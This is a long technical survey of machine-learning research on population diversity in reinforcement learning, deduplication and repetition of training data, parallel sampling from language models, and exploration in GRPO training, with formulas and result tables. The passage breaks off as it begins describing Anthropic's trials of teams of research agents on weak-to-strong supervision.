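In *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues proposed measuring the population as a whole. They arrange the similarities between all pairs of policies in a square table, with 1 for the similarity of each policy to itself, and compute the table's determinant. For two policies with similarity s, this is

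1 − s^2

Two identical policies score 0 and two completely dissimilar ones score 1. A similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 0.19, and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.75. The determinant is the squared volume of a shape whose edges represent the policies. If two edges coincide, the shape is flat and its volume is zero. The trio with two identical policies therefore scores 0, while a trio whose pairwise similarities are all 0.5 scores 0.5. Averaging the pairwise differences, with each difference taken as 1 − s, would reverse this ranking, giving the first trio 0.67 and the second 0.5.

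A population can have a large determinant even if its policies earn little reward, so Parker-Holder's method maximises a combination of reward and diversity, and adjusts the balance between them during training.

### When added diversity helped and when it hurt

Singla's team ran SAPG on five tasks with and without the randomness bonus for followers. The comparison roughly shows the effect of extra variety when training already uses a population.

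| Task | Without bonus | With bonus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn an object | 33.2 | 38.6 | +16% |
| Turn a cube (Shadow Hand) | 11,700 | 12,800 | +9% |
| Lift and hold | 35.7 | 33.4 | −6% |
| Throw | 23.7 | 18.7 | −21% |
| Turn a cube (Allegro Hand) | 12,300 | 9,140 | −26% |

The bonus helped most in turning an object, a task that Singla and colleagues consider especially open to unexpected strategies, such as using the table to rotate the object. On other tasks, it often just made the followers worse. It had opposite effects on the two hands that turn a cube, so a description of the task doesn't reliably predict the bonus's effect.

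The shape of the environment seems to matter in a similar way. When obstacles separate the places worth visiting, a policy that specialises in one route can get further along it than a generalist. On open ground a generalist loses little, and it learns from all the data instead of a fiftieth of it. Walking on flat ground is also fairly easy, and Shitanda and colleagues found only small differences between the algorithms there, with DexPBT's independent policies learning fastest.

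Whether distance between policies is harmful depends on the learner. SAPG's leader has to reweight the followers' records, so it gets little from a follower that behaves very differently. The learner in the 2025 grid worlds used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly and can use records from any policy without reweighting them. It needed records from distant policies because only those led to distant goals. The best amount of variety in a population therefore can't be determined until the shared system's learning method is chosen.

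All the robot-hand tasks also gave frequent partial rewards, which guide even a single policy towards success, so they are a weak test of exploration when reward is rare. Reward was rare in K-Myriad's ant task, where the varied population gave a faster start but no lasting advantage.

In SAPG and CPO, the policies need to differ only during training. The developer trains six policies but needs to release only the leader, so every deployed copy can behave the same way. This works because the followers make their mistakes in a simulator. If a company's only source of experience is its customers, the followers have to serve some of those customers.

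## Experiments on duplicated training data

Two records from simulated robots are rarely identical, so simulator experiments measure redundancy only indirectly. Text allows more direct tests, because a researcher can put the same document into a language model's training data any number of times and compare the results with training on new documents. The web also contains huge numbers of copies, which developers routinely use software to find and remove in a process called deduplication.

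### How programs find duplicates

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, applied two such programs to four standard datasets. The program for exact copies joins all the documents into one sequence and lists its suffixes alphabetically, a suffix being the text from some position to the end. The suffixes of "banana", for example, are listed as a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Suffixes that begin with the same passage are next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" are here, so one pass down the list finds every repeat. Lee's team removed repeats of 50 tokens or more.

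For near-copies the team used MinHash, which compares the sets of five-token phrases in two documents. Their overlap, s, is the number of phrases that occur in both documents divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair of documents directly would take far too long, so the program computes 9,000 numbers, or hashes, from each document's phrases and sorts them into 450 groups of 20. Any one hash agrees between two documents with probability s. The program flags the pair if all 20 hashes agree in at least one group, which has probability

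1 − (1 − s^20)^450

The chance that the rule flags a pair of documents is 2% for an overlap of 0.6, 30% for 0.7 and 99.5% for 0.8, so it works as a fairly sharp cut-off. A slower comparison then checks that a few edits would turn one document into the other.

Neither program would match a document with its translation, because the two texts share almost no phrases, but embeddings can. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) used this method on about 190 million web documents that had already gone through ordinary deduplication.

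### What removing duplicates does to a model

Lee's team also examined C4, a widely used collection of web pages that had already been deduplicated, and still found that 3% of its documents were near-copies and 7% of its tokens belonged to repeated passages. In a collection of news articles, the figures were 14% and 19%. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred more than 60,000 times in C4. Much of the near-duplicate text in C4 was computer-generated, such as flight advertisements that differed only in their cities and dates.

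Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) on C4 with and without the duplicates. After one epoch, or pass through the data, they had each model generate text without a prompt. About 1.9% of the tokens from the model trained on the original data were in long passages copied word for word from that data, compared with less than 0.2% after deduplication. Overall, the models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text at least as well as the model trained on the original data, and in some cases clearly better, despite training on less text.

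Models trained on deduplicated data did worse on test passages that had near-copies in the original training data. This matters little if the passages are advertisements, but it shows that a model learns from frequency which texts are common. Overlap between training and test data also distorts test results. An older model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 10 on test passages with near-copies in its training data and 24 on the rest.

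### The value of a second or a tenth pass

Deduplication makes a dataset smaller, and developers who run short of text then train on it several times. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computation, training for up to about four epochs on the same text is nearly as good as training on new text. Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition in more detail in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, using models with 23 million to 361 million parameters in their main experiment.

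They define the value by comparison with new data. Suppose a model trains on U unique tokens and processes D tokens in total, including repeats. Let U_eq be the number of new tokens that would have made the same model equally good in one epoch. The value of a repeated token is then

(U_eq − U) / (D − U)

If four epochs on a billion tokens are as good as one epoch on 3.4 billion, the three billion repeated tokens are equivalent to 2.4 billion new ones, so each repeated token has the value of 0.8 of a new token. Chai and Xiong found about this value for a model with 59 million parameters and a value of 0.59 for a model with a billion parameters.

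A second epoch was worth nearly as much as new data in every setting of the main experiment, with values from 0.87 to 1.02. With eight epochs, the average value of the repeats depended on how much training the model got for its size. It was zero or less at five tokens per parameter and about 0.65 at 300. A value below zero means that the model would have performed better if training had stopped after one epoch.

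Chai and Xiong also measured the cost of repetition, meaning how much worse a model predicts unseen text than the same model given an equal number of new tokens. With R epochs and N parameters, the cost in bits per byte of text is about

0.02 × ((R − 1) × N / U)^1.07

Training for four epochs with five unique tokens per parameter carries a loss penalty of about 0.012 bits. Doubling the model's size without adding data raises the penalty to 0.025 bits, but doubling both leaves it at about 0.012. In a separate experiment on a fixed set of one billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with two billion. When the unique data grew with the model, the best number hardly changed on web text.

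The arrangement of the repeats also matters. Repeating each section R times before moving to the next raised the error by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole dataset R times. Shuffling the sections within each epoch made almost no difference. Concentrating the same number of repeats on fewer passages raised the error slightly. Repetition did more harm with code than with books, which is relevant to coding agents. Chai and Xiong connect this difference with code's lower entropy (greater predictability).

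Chai and Xiong also tried splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass. This superficial variety made models worse when they trained for up to four epochs and better when they trained for eight or more. At 16 epochs, it removed much, but not all, of the damage from repetition. The models were small and trained without weight decay, a standard technique that reduces this damage, so a frontier developer should expect different constants.

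### A few records repeated many times

Training for several epochs repeats every document equally often, but on the web some documents are duplicated more than others, and the same is probably true of agents' logs. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) took 90% of each model's training tokens from documents that occurred once. The other 10% came from a smaller pool of documents, repeated up to 20,000 times and mixed at random with the rest. They used a smaller pool when they repeated it more, to keep the share of repeated text constant.

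The harm was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. A model with 34 million parameters did worst with a pool of about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times, and one with 344 million parameters did worst with 4.5 million tokens repeated 155 times. A few repeats of a large pool resemble an extra epoch and do little harm. A tiny pool is presumably easy to memorise, whereas a pool of intermediate size takes up much more of the model's capacity. Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated data, so the effect doesn't seem limited to language models.

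At its worst point, the larger model did only as well as a model trained without repeats on 67% of the computation, so about a third of its computation was effectively lost. If the repeated tokens had added nothing, the lost share would have been closer to a tenth. Redundancy in pooled experience was defined as the share that adds nothing, but some of the redundant data here did harm.

At the worst point, the 34-million-parameter model lost the equivalent of 19% of its computation, which suggests that repetition harms larger models more. But Chai and Xiong found the opposite when they filled half of a training run with text repeated eight times and kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed. The resulting increase in error fell from 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters to 0.022 at 1.2 billion. The results conflict mostly because they are in different units. The curve that Chudnovsky's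 team used to convert prediction error into computation implies that the increase in error at the worst point roughly halved between their smallest and largest models. This smaller increase corresponds to more computation in the larger model because further improvement takes more computation as a model improves. The team fitted that curve to only six training runs, so the existence of the peak is better established than the exact percentages.

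### Why duplicates depend on the learner

So far, a duplicate has meant a text with the same or nearly the same words as another. Kazdan and colleagues asked when semantic duplicates, which have the same meaning in different words, also produce the same training signal.

For each of 1,000 documents, the researchers computed the gradient, which is the direction in which training on that document would move all the model's weights. They then altered the document and computed the gradient again. Some alterations were superficial, such as dropping 5% of the words or capitalising every other letter, and others were translations into Chinese, French and German. For comparison, they also measured how similar the gradients were for pairs of unrelated English documents.

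In small models, the gradients of a document and its altered version were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English documents, and sometimes less similar. The language or capitalization affected the gradients more than the meaning did. In more capable models, the altered version's gradient was consistently closer to the original's. The similarity also grew during training, and larger models needed fewer steps to reach a given level. When a developer averages weight changes across copies, a copy that trains on a translation therefore contributes something new to a weak model but much less to a strong one. This is partly a sign of the strong model's success, since it can learn from the English version most of what it would learn from the French one.

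Kazdan's team summarise this in a formula. Suppose the data contain K equally common meanings, and let ρ be the similarity between gradients for two texts with the same meaning. Then n documents are worth about

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

independent ones. This is the formula for effective sample size among correlated copies, with ρ/K as the correlation, and the ceiling is K/ρ. With ten million documents and a million meanings, a model with ρ = 0.1 gets the equivalent of five million independent documents, and one with ρ = 0.8 gets about 1.1 million. (These values are invented for illustration.)

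Large models also train on larger collections, where semantic duplicates are more common. Kazdan and colleagues used embeddings to measure the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour in samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents. This distance shrank at a steady rate as the samples grew to about a million documents, and much faster beyond ten million. In a collection of text written by language models, the faster decline began at a tenth of the size. The result depends on one embedding model, which may place some texts closer together than their meanings are.

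### Training runs with a limited pool

To find out how much limited variety hurts performance, Kazdan's team trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million, so the same document could come up repeatedly. Small models did about as well as usual even with small pools. As models got larger, they fell further behind models of the same size trained on practically unlimited documents. A developer who tested a small pool only on small models would therefore have overestimated how well a large model would do with it.

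The team's scaling law describes the damage. If L(C) is the prediction error with unlimited documents and C units of computation, the error with K distinct documents is

L(C) × (1 + a × C^β × K^−γ)

where a, β and γ are constants fitted to the runs. The formula's average error was 0.8%. It was still only 0.9% when the team estimated K from the embeddings instead of using the true number. They do this by finding the share q of documents in a sample of n that have a duplicate in the same sample, and then computing

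K ≈ (n − 1) / −ln(1 − q)

If 10% of 100,000 sampled documents have a duplicate, for example, K is about 950,000.

These runs support the claim about semantic duplicates less directly than the gradients do. The team couldn't afford to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates, so it used exact repeats as a worst case. An exact repeat has the same gradient as the original in a model of any size, so the runs can't show that shared meaning becomes more harmful as models grow. The larger models also trained on more tokens, so each document in a given pool was repeated more often. Chai and Xiong's formula implies a growing penalty from this repetition alone, regardless of meaning. The gradients show that capable models get similar signals from semantic duplicates, and the runs show that exact repeats harm small models. It is reasonable to infer from these two results that semantic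 duplicates harm large models, but none of these studies tested it.

### Near-duplicates that are not equivalent

*On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence against merging items just because they look alike. A language model's tokens are subwords, or word fragments, and its vocabulary often contains pairs such as "now" and "Now". One might expect merging these pairs to make learning easier, because the model initially has no information that they are related.

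The team first created perfect duplicates by giving every subword in the vocabulary a twin and choosing between the two at random each time the subword occurred. The model needed roughly 17% more data to do as well as it would have without the twins. It still learned that the twins were equivalent. When the researchers trained it further on various tasks using only one twin of each pair, it did just as well on tests that used the other.

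They then merged natural near-duplicates, which differed only in capital letters, a space or a plural ending. This hurt the model as much as removing 5% to 10% of the training data, whereas merging equivalent forms should have helped slightly. The model had represented the natural pairs as much less alike than the artificial twins, with average cosine similarities of 0.4 and 0.8. When the team merged one kind of pair at a time and marked which form had occurred, most of the harm disappeared, but the model still did no better than one with the original vocabulary.

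The experiment used models of about 100 million parameters. It also merged subwords, which alters every document, whereas ordinary deduplication removes some documents and leaves the rest intact. Its figure of 5% to 10% therefore shouldn't carry over to other data. More generally, small, regular differences can contain information that a person would overlook.

### What this implies for agents' logs

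All these experiments used written text, so applying their results to logs from many copies of an agent is an inference. The results might matter in cases like that of the thousand coding agents that encounter the same broken library.

If 979 agents pin the old version and succeed, a developer who trains a model to imitate successful logs has hundreds of near-copies of one solution. Chudnovsky's results suggest that these could harm the model as well as waste computation, although the most harmful number of repeats will be different for a large model and for logs that vary in wording. The logs would also arrive in a burst, and training on them in order of arrival would resemble the consecutive repeats that did badly in Chai and Xiong's experiment, so mixing them with older logs should help. If the developer sets some of the burst aside as a test, the model's score will be too high because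 the test will contain near-copies of logs it trained on, as with Lee's news articles.

Failures need more careful treatment because the cause may be clear only when a failure is compared with a success, as with the builds on versions 82 and 81. If those two logs are 1,000 tokens long, differ only in the version number and break off before the result, their five-token phrases overlap by about 99%. MinHash would almost certainly flag them as duplicates, and a developer would keep only one. Replacing all version numbers with a placeholder, as a program might do to tidy up logs, would also hide the difference, much like merging "now" and "Now". A safer rule would compare the software versions, actions and outcomes separately and treat two logs as duplicates only if all of these match.

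The number of duplicates is informative even when the duplicates are exact. If a repair works 700 times and fails 300 times, keeping one log of each outcome makes it look as if the repair works half the time. Keeping one log per situation would also train the model as if a fault that affects half of all users were no more common than one that affects a single user. A developer could avoid both problems by storing a few full examples with a count of each outcome, then giving common situations more weight in training, but less than proportionally. With square-root weights, a situation that occurred 10,000 times would count 100 times as much as one that occurred once.

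Uneven frequencies also make variety hard to summarise. Suppose half of a fleet's logs concern one situation and the rest are spread evenly over a million others. Kazdan's method, applied to a sample of 100,000 logs, would estimate about 135,000 distinct situations. The method's underlying definition of K, one divided by the chance that two random logs match, gives four. A developer could not learn from either number how many rare situations the fleet had met.

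Finally, a fixed rule for deleting duplicates may not suit the next model. An earlier model may have learned different things from two logs only because they were worded differently, while a more capable model may learn the same thing from both. The more capable model may also be able to learn from a small difference that the earlier one did not use. Where storage is cheap and privacy rules allow, a developer could keep the original logs and choose a new training set from them for each model.

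## Experiments on parallel samples from one language model

A fleet's logs are repetitive partly because the same model writes all of them. Researchers can study this with little compute by giving one language model the same short task many times. The model picks each token at random from a range of likely ones, so its answers usually differ at least in wording.

Researchers usually measure the benefit of repeated sampling with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a task with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula that gives the chance of seeing a rare event at least once in k tries. Separate answers to one prompt are independent draws, but they all come from the same distribution, which may be narrow.

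### Votes among identical and varied agents

When nobody can check the sampled answers, a developer has to choose among them, often by majority vote. Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, and its wrong answer to a given question is always the same. A single sample is right 50% of the time overall. A majority vote over 15 samples is right 79% of the time on the easier half and 21% on the harder half, so its average is also 50%.

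In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested groups of 2 to 16 agents on seven sets of questions about arithmetic, logic, medicine and common sense. The agents ran on three small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and either voted once or debated for four rounds. Some groups mixed the models, and in some each agent had a different persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician.

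| Group | Agents needed to match a vote of 16 identical agents | Best accuracy, vote | Best accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 16 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Same model, different personas | 8 | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Different models, no personas | 4 | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% | 77.4% |

Two agents that differed in both model and persona scored 67.7% in the vote, compared with 65.3% for 16 identical agents. Scores for identical agents stopped improving at a group size of about four. The comparison somewhat favors the mixed groups, because the figures for identical agents are averages over three runs, one for each model, while a mixed group may benefit simply from containing the best of the three. A comparison with 16 copies of the best model would have been stricter.

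The second row matters most to a developer who wants the same weights in every copy. Different personas raised the best accuracy by only about half a point when all the agents ran on one model, but by five or six points when the models differed as well. Varying the instructions therefore did little to make up for the lack of different weights, at least with these small models.

In a smaller test on formal logic, personas raised GPT-4.1 mini's voting accuracy by about six points. But expanding the varied group from 2 to 16 agents lowered its accuracy from 55.6% to 52.4%. Yang and colleagues also report a gain of 39 points for GPT-5 mini, whose identical agents had scored between 0% and 6%. Guessing would score about 25% on four-option questions, so that gain probably reflects an answer-formatting problem.

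### Effective channels

Yang and colleagues explain these results with the chain rule of information, which counts only the information each agent adds to what the others provide. They define an effective channel as one independent source of information about the answer. Two agents provide two channels if they reason differently, but only one if they reason in nearly the same way.

Let K be the number of effective channels. The team assumes that the answer depends on several independent pieces of evidence, and that each channel reveals any given piece with probability α, independently of the other channels. A piece then stays hidden from all K channels with probability (1 − α)^K. Adding up the pieces shows that the average uncertainty that remains is at most

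(1 − α)^K × the initial uncertainty about the answer

With α = 0.3, one channel leaves at most 70% of the uncertainty, two leave 49%, four leave 24% and eight leave 6%. The early channels therefore help most, even though all are equally good.

Yang and colleagues call these assumptions idealised. Real agents share blind spots, and some pieces of evidence are much harder to find than others. The model also doesn't account for an agent that is confidently wrong, and a majority vote may discard evidence that one agent found. Most importantly, the bound takes K as given, so the number of channels that 16 copies provide has to be measured.

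The team estimates this with K\*, which needs no answer key. A program converts each agent's output into an embedding and puts the cosine similarities of all pairs in a matrix. It scales the matrix so that its eigenvalues sum to 1, computes their entropy H in bits, and takes K\* = 2^H. For two outputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. K\* is therefore 2 when s = 0, about 1.75 when s = 0.5, about 1.2 when s = 0.9, and 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction (s = 1).

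On a set of school science questions, the votes gave these results:

| Group | K\* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| Same model, different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models, no personas | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Even the most varied groups appear to have had only about one and a half channels. But K\* ranks the middle two rows in the wrong order, since personas raised it three times as much as mixing models did but improved accuracy far less. Embeddings apparently pick up differences in style or approach that have little effect on which questions the agents get wrong.

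### Variety among correct and incorrect answers

Yang and colleagues then computed K\* separately for the agents that answered correctly and those that answered incorrectly. Across all their experiments, the number of agents and the type of group together explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the overall K\* raised this to 21%, and adding the K\* of the correct agents instead raised it to 39%. The K\* of the incorrect agents added almost nothing. They conclude that only variety among correct lines of reasoning reliably helps.

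This is plausible, since a random change of approach often just produces a new mistake. However, the statistics exaggerate the relationship with accuracy. K\* tends to rise with the number of outputs, so K\* for correct outputs partly rises automatically when more agents are correct. The finding is also about votes and debates, where a wrong answer is useless at best, but a learner that trains on pooled experience might still benefit from seeing several different kinds of failure.

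### Search agents that open with the same query

In tasks with several steps, a small early difference could grow into a large one, as it does for random walkers on a well-connected graph. Murali, Coelho and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Parallel Sampling* that this often doesn't happen when agents search for information. They ran four independent threads of one agent on each question, with up to eight rounds of searching and reading. The threads usually started with almost the same query, retrieved overlapping documents, and based their next queries on what they had just read.

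The team measured the difference between two queries as the share of their combined words that occur in only one of them. The four opening queries for a question typically differed by about 0.2 on average. The average was 0.098 for a question that asked for the number of a NASA research award. All four threads put every name from that question into one search, found the same wrong award number in another paper, and used up their remaining rounds without finding the right one.

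The remedy, DivInit, changes only the opening:

1. The model lists 16 possible first queries in a single call.
2. A program picks the two that differ most.
3. It then adds the query that is farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen, and repeats this until it has four.
4. Each of the four threads starts from one of these queries and continues as usual.

This takes 29 model calls instead of 32 because one call replaces four. The typical difference between opening queries rose to about 0.85. The table shows average pass@4 on five sets of questions that require facts from several documents.

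| Model | Ordinary threads | Varied first queries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.0% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.5% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.6% | 46.0% |
| Gemma3-4B | 28.0% | 34.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.0% | 50.2% |

The gains were between five and seven points for all but the smallest model, which perhaps couldn't make good use of an unusual starting point. Raising the temperature, which makes each choice of token more random, improved the ordinary threads but did not close the gap. Choosing varied queries in later rounds too brought little extra benefit, since threads that started apart tended to stay apart.

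These results partly resolve a question left open by the theory of seed sampling. A language model's early choice can set its line of search for the rest of a short task, so copies with identical weights can get useful variety from different starting instructions. The instructions here were specific to the question, unlike the general personas in the voting experiments. The selection step also seems to matter. On GAIA, a set of 103 questions for general assistants, pass@4 was 34.0% with the four most different queries from the list of 16 and 27.2% with four picked at random from the same list. The gap is only seven questions, though, and DivInit averaged 30.2% in the main experiment.

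Achieving the pass@4 score in practice also requires somebody to recognise the right answer among the four. Murali and colleagues report that the advantage remains when another agent combines the threads into one answer, but that the combined answers still fall short of pass@4. They did not test coding or other tool use, and agents in teams that work for hours or days have many more chances to diverge.

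### Groups that give no training signal

Parallel samples are also the raw material of training. Developers often train models on problems whose answers a program can check, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts, or rollouts, at each problem, and each rollout gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

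Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely. Suppose one of eight rollouts succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The program then sets all the advantages to zero, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where to Spend Rollouts*, and the group has no effect on the policy.

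At a success rate of 5%, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.95^8, or 66%, so about two thirds of the groups are wasted. The table shows the chance that the rollouts in a group all succeed or all fail.

| Success rate | 8 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 72% |
| 5% | 66% | 19% |
| 20% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | less than 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 19% |

Eight wrong proofs produce no signal either, even if they are completely different and a human reader might learn a lot from them. But a narrow policy makes the problem worse. Suppose that two models each solve 5% of a set of problems on average. The first has a 5% chance on every problem, so about a third of its groups of eight contain both successes and failures. The second repeats the same answer every time it tries a problem, and is right on one problem in 20, so none of its groups contain both and it can't learn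 from its own attempts.

The waste tends to grow during training. In *Shuffle-R1*, Zhu, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained models that handle both images and text, and found that most advantages were close to zero and that the share of rollouts with any effect on the weights kept falling. Easy problems soon produced only successes, while hard ones continued to produce failures. Their method generates 16 rollouts per problem and pairs the highest advantage with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It trains on the half of the pairs with the greatest contrast and uses high-contrast pairs more often. With this method, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 47.9% on a geometry test, compared with 42.6% with ordinary GRPO.

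Wang and colleagues instead move rollouts to the problems where another success would be most valuable. Their method, HORA, first makes eight attempts at every problem. It then gives each further attempt to the problem where that attempt is most likely to produce the first success among the additional ones. These are the probabilities it uses, starting from the assumption that all success rates are equally likely:

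| Successes in first 8 attempts | 1st extra attempt | 2nd extra attempt | 3rd extra attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| 4 | 50% | 23% | 11% |
| 8 | 90% | 8% | 1% |

An easy problem gets one or two more attempts and then no more, while a hard one remains eligible for further attempts. With the same total number of rollouts, HORA had about the same pass@1 as GRPO and raised pass@1024 on a 2025 mathematics competition by up to 13.3 percentage points. The competition has 30 problems, so the largest gain is four more problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

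### How lost variety spreads to unsolved problems

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that a model's behaviour on a problem changes during training even if all the rollouts on that problem fail, which leaves GRPO with no signal from it. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and counted the different answers each model produced during training. For comparison, they drew the same number of answers from each model as it was before training.

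The models under training solved problems faster at first, but eventually solved fewer of the training problems than the untrained models did with the same number of samples. They also gave fewer different answers to problems they had never solved. Training had concentrated their answers to the problems they solved on single answers, and this narrowing carried over to problems where they had earned no reward. Song and colleagues call this the transfer of diversity degradation.

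The model uses the same weights for every problem, so a change that makes its answers less varied in algebra can make them less varied in geometry too. If a fleet pools its experience as weights, and most of that experience comes from routine tasks that the copies already do well, training on it could narrow their behaviour on the rare, difficult tasks where the developer most needs them to try different things.

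### Rewarding different answers

Song and colleagues added a reward for variety. On these problems a model gave fewer than 50 different final answers on average, even with many samples, so a program can count them. One version gives a bonus of 1/√N to an answer that the model has produced N times during training. Another penalizes each rollout according to the share of its group that reached the same answer.

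The bonus for rare answers is the same kind of optimistic rule that sent every agent down the same chain in the experiments on shared exploration. All the rollouts in a group could earn the bonus by giving the same rare answer. The penalty prevents this, but a model could avoid most of the penalty by cycling through the same eight wrong answers. The table shows pass@32 on test problems after training on a standard set of mathematics problems, averaged over three runs.

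| Training method | Llama, best point | Llama, end | Qwen, best point | Qwen, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.5% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 59.3% |
| Bonus for rare answers | 47.2% | 42.5% | 63.5% | 58.2% |
| Penalty for repeats in a group | 46.7% | 42.6% | 62.9% | 61.0% |

By the end of training, the penalty had helped both models and the bonus only one. Subtracting a constant from the bonus, so that common answers lose reward, made it more reliable on single attempts. But every method ended well below its peak. Ordinary GRPO stopped at its peak would have beaten both the penalty and the bonus at the end of training, although choosing the stopping point in hindsight favors GRPO.

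### Getting different plans from one model

A developer can also get more varied attempts by asking the model for several in one call. Kang and Zhang (2025), in *The Road Less Traveled*, asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to name places in China by province, city and district. In 500 separate calls it named only 11 different places. When each call had to list five places, 500 answers contained 22 different ones, and with ten places per call they contained 80. China has roughly 2,800 counties and districts, so 500 uniformly random picks would have contained about 460 different ones. The model could name many more places than it did in separate calls, where it had no access to its other answers.

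In the next experiment, a smaller model earned a reward for naming any of 20 secret places. With 16 separate samples per step, training settled on the first correct place it found. Every sample then named that place, so all the rewards were equal and learning stopped with 5% of the places found. When the model instead listed its 16 answers in sequence, it eventually found 77%. Switching the stalled model to lists also restarted its progress.

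Kang and Zhang have the model list short plans and then carry out each one separately, because complete solutions to long problems are too long to list. In simple games, the agent proposes different actions one after another at each step. It solved 34% of Sokoban puzzles, versus 16% with ordinary training and 15% with a standard bonus for random behaviour. In two other games, it beat the better of these two baselines by four and five points.

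Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, get different attempts from a smaller model of the same family. On competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model does worse than an 8-billion-parameter one when each gets a single attempt, but better when each gets 32 or more. Their method first trains the larger model mostly on the smaller one's rollouts, then gradually shifts to the larger model's own. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the smaller one, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a 2024 competition rose by 8.8 points, and generating the rollouts took less computation.

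Xu and colleagues explain why a higher temperature is less useful than a smaller model. If the extra randomness gives a model a 1% chance of departing from its plan at each token, the model has less than a 1% chance of still following the plan after 500 tokens. A smaller model differs from the larger one in the same way throughout the solution, so it has the same advantage over a higher temperature that a fixed seed has over fresh noise at every step.

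The largest reported improvement is the hardest to interpret. In *DPEPO*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to control four copies of a simulated household at once and reduced its reward when it repeated actions within or across copies. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success rose from 77.5% with GRPO to 98.2%. But the agent succeeds if it reaches the goal in any of the four copies. If four independent attempts each had a 77.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.7% of the time. Four ordinary agents would fall below this figure because some tasks are harder than others, but much of the gain could still come from having four attempts. The agent had also been trained on about 500 examples of parallel exploration beforehand.

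### Whether different models make different mistakes

Mixing models produced the clearest gains in the voting experiments, but it helps avoid shared blind spots only to the extent that the models differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

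Responses to open-ended requests show a similar pattern. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 real requests that have many good answers and compared what different models wrote. Each model repeated itself, and different models also wrote very similar text. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all of them fell into two clusters, a larger one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Part of the resemblance is probably because developers train their models on much of the same web text and often on one another's outputs.

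The gain that Yang's team found by mixing three small models may be larger than a developer would get from mixing today's strongest ones. If the best models increasingly make the same mistakes, adding a second model helps less as both improve. The remaining differences could still help find rare faults, where it is enough for one model to try something unusual.

Mixing models also rules out the easiest way to pool experience, which is to average the weight changes of identical copies. Weights in differently built models don't correspond, so these models have to share text or rollouts instead. A rollout is less useful to a learner that would hardly ever have produced it. Xu's team limited this problem by choosing an explorer from the same family as the learner and phasing it out during training.

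## Trials of agent teams that work for hours or days

An agent that works for several days builds on its own earlier results, so copies that start alike have time to diverge. If they can read one another's results, they may instead all follow whichever copy is ahead. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published several trials of such teams in 2026 and observed both outcomes.

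### Nine research agents with and without directions

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open research problem. A small, error-prone model (the teacher) labels a set of examples, and a larger model (the student) trains on those labels. The agents had to find training methods that make the student much better than its teacher. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

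PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

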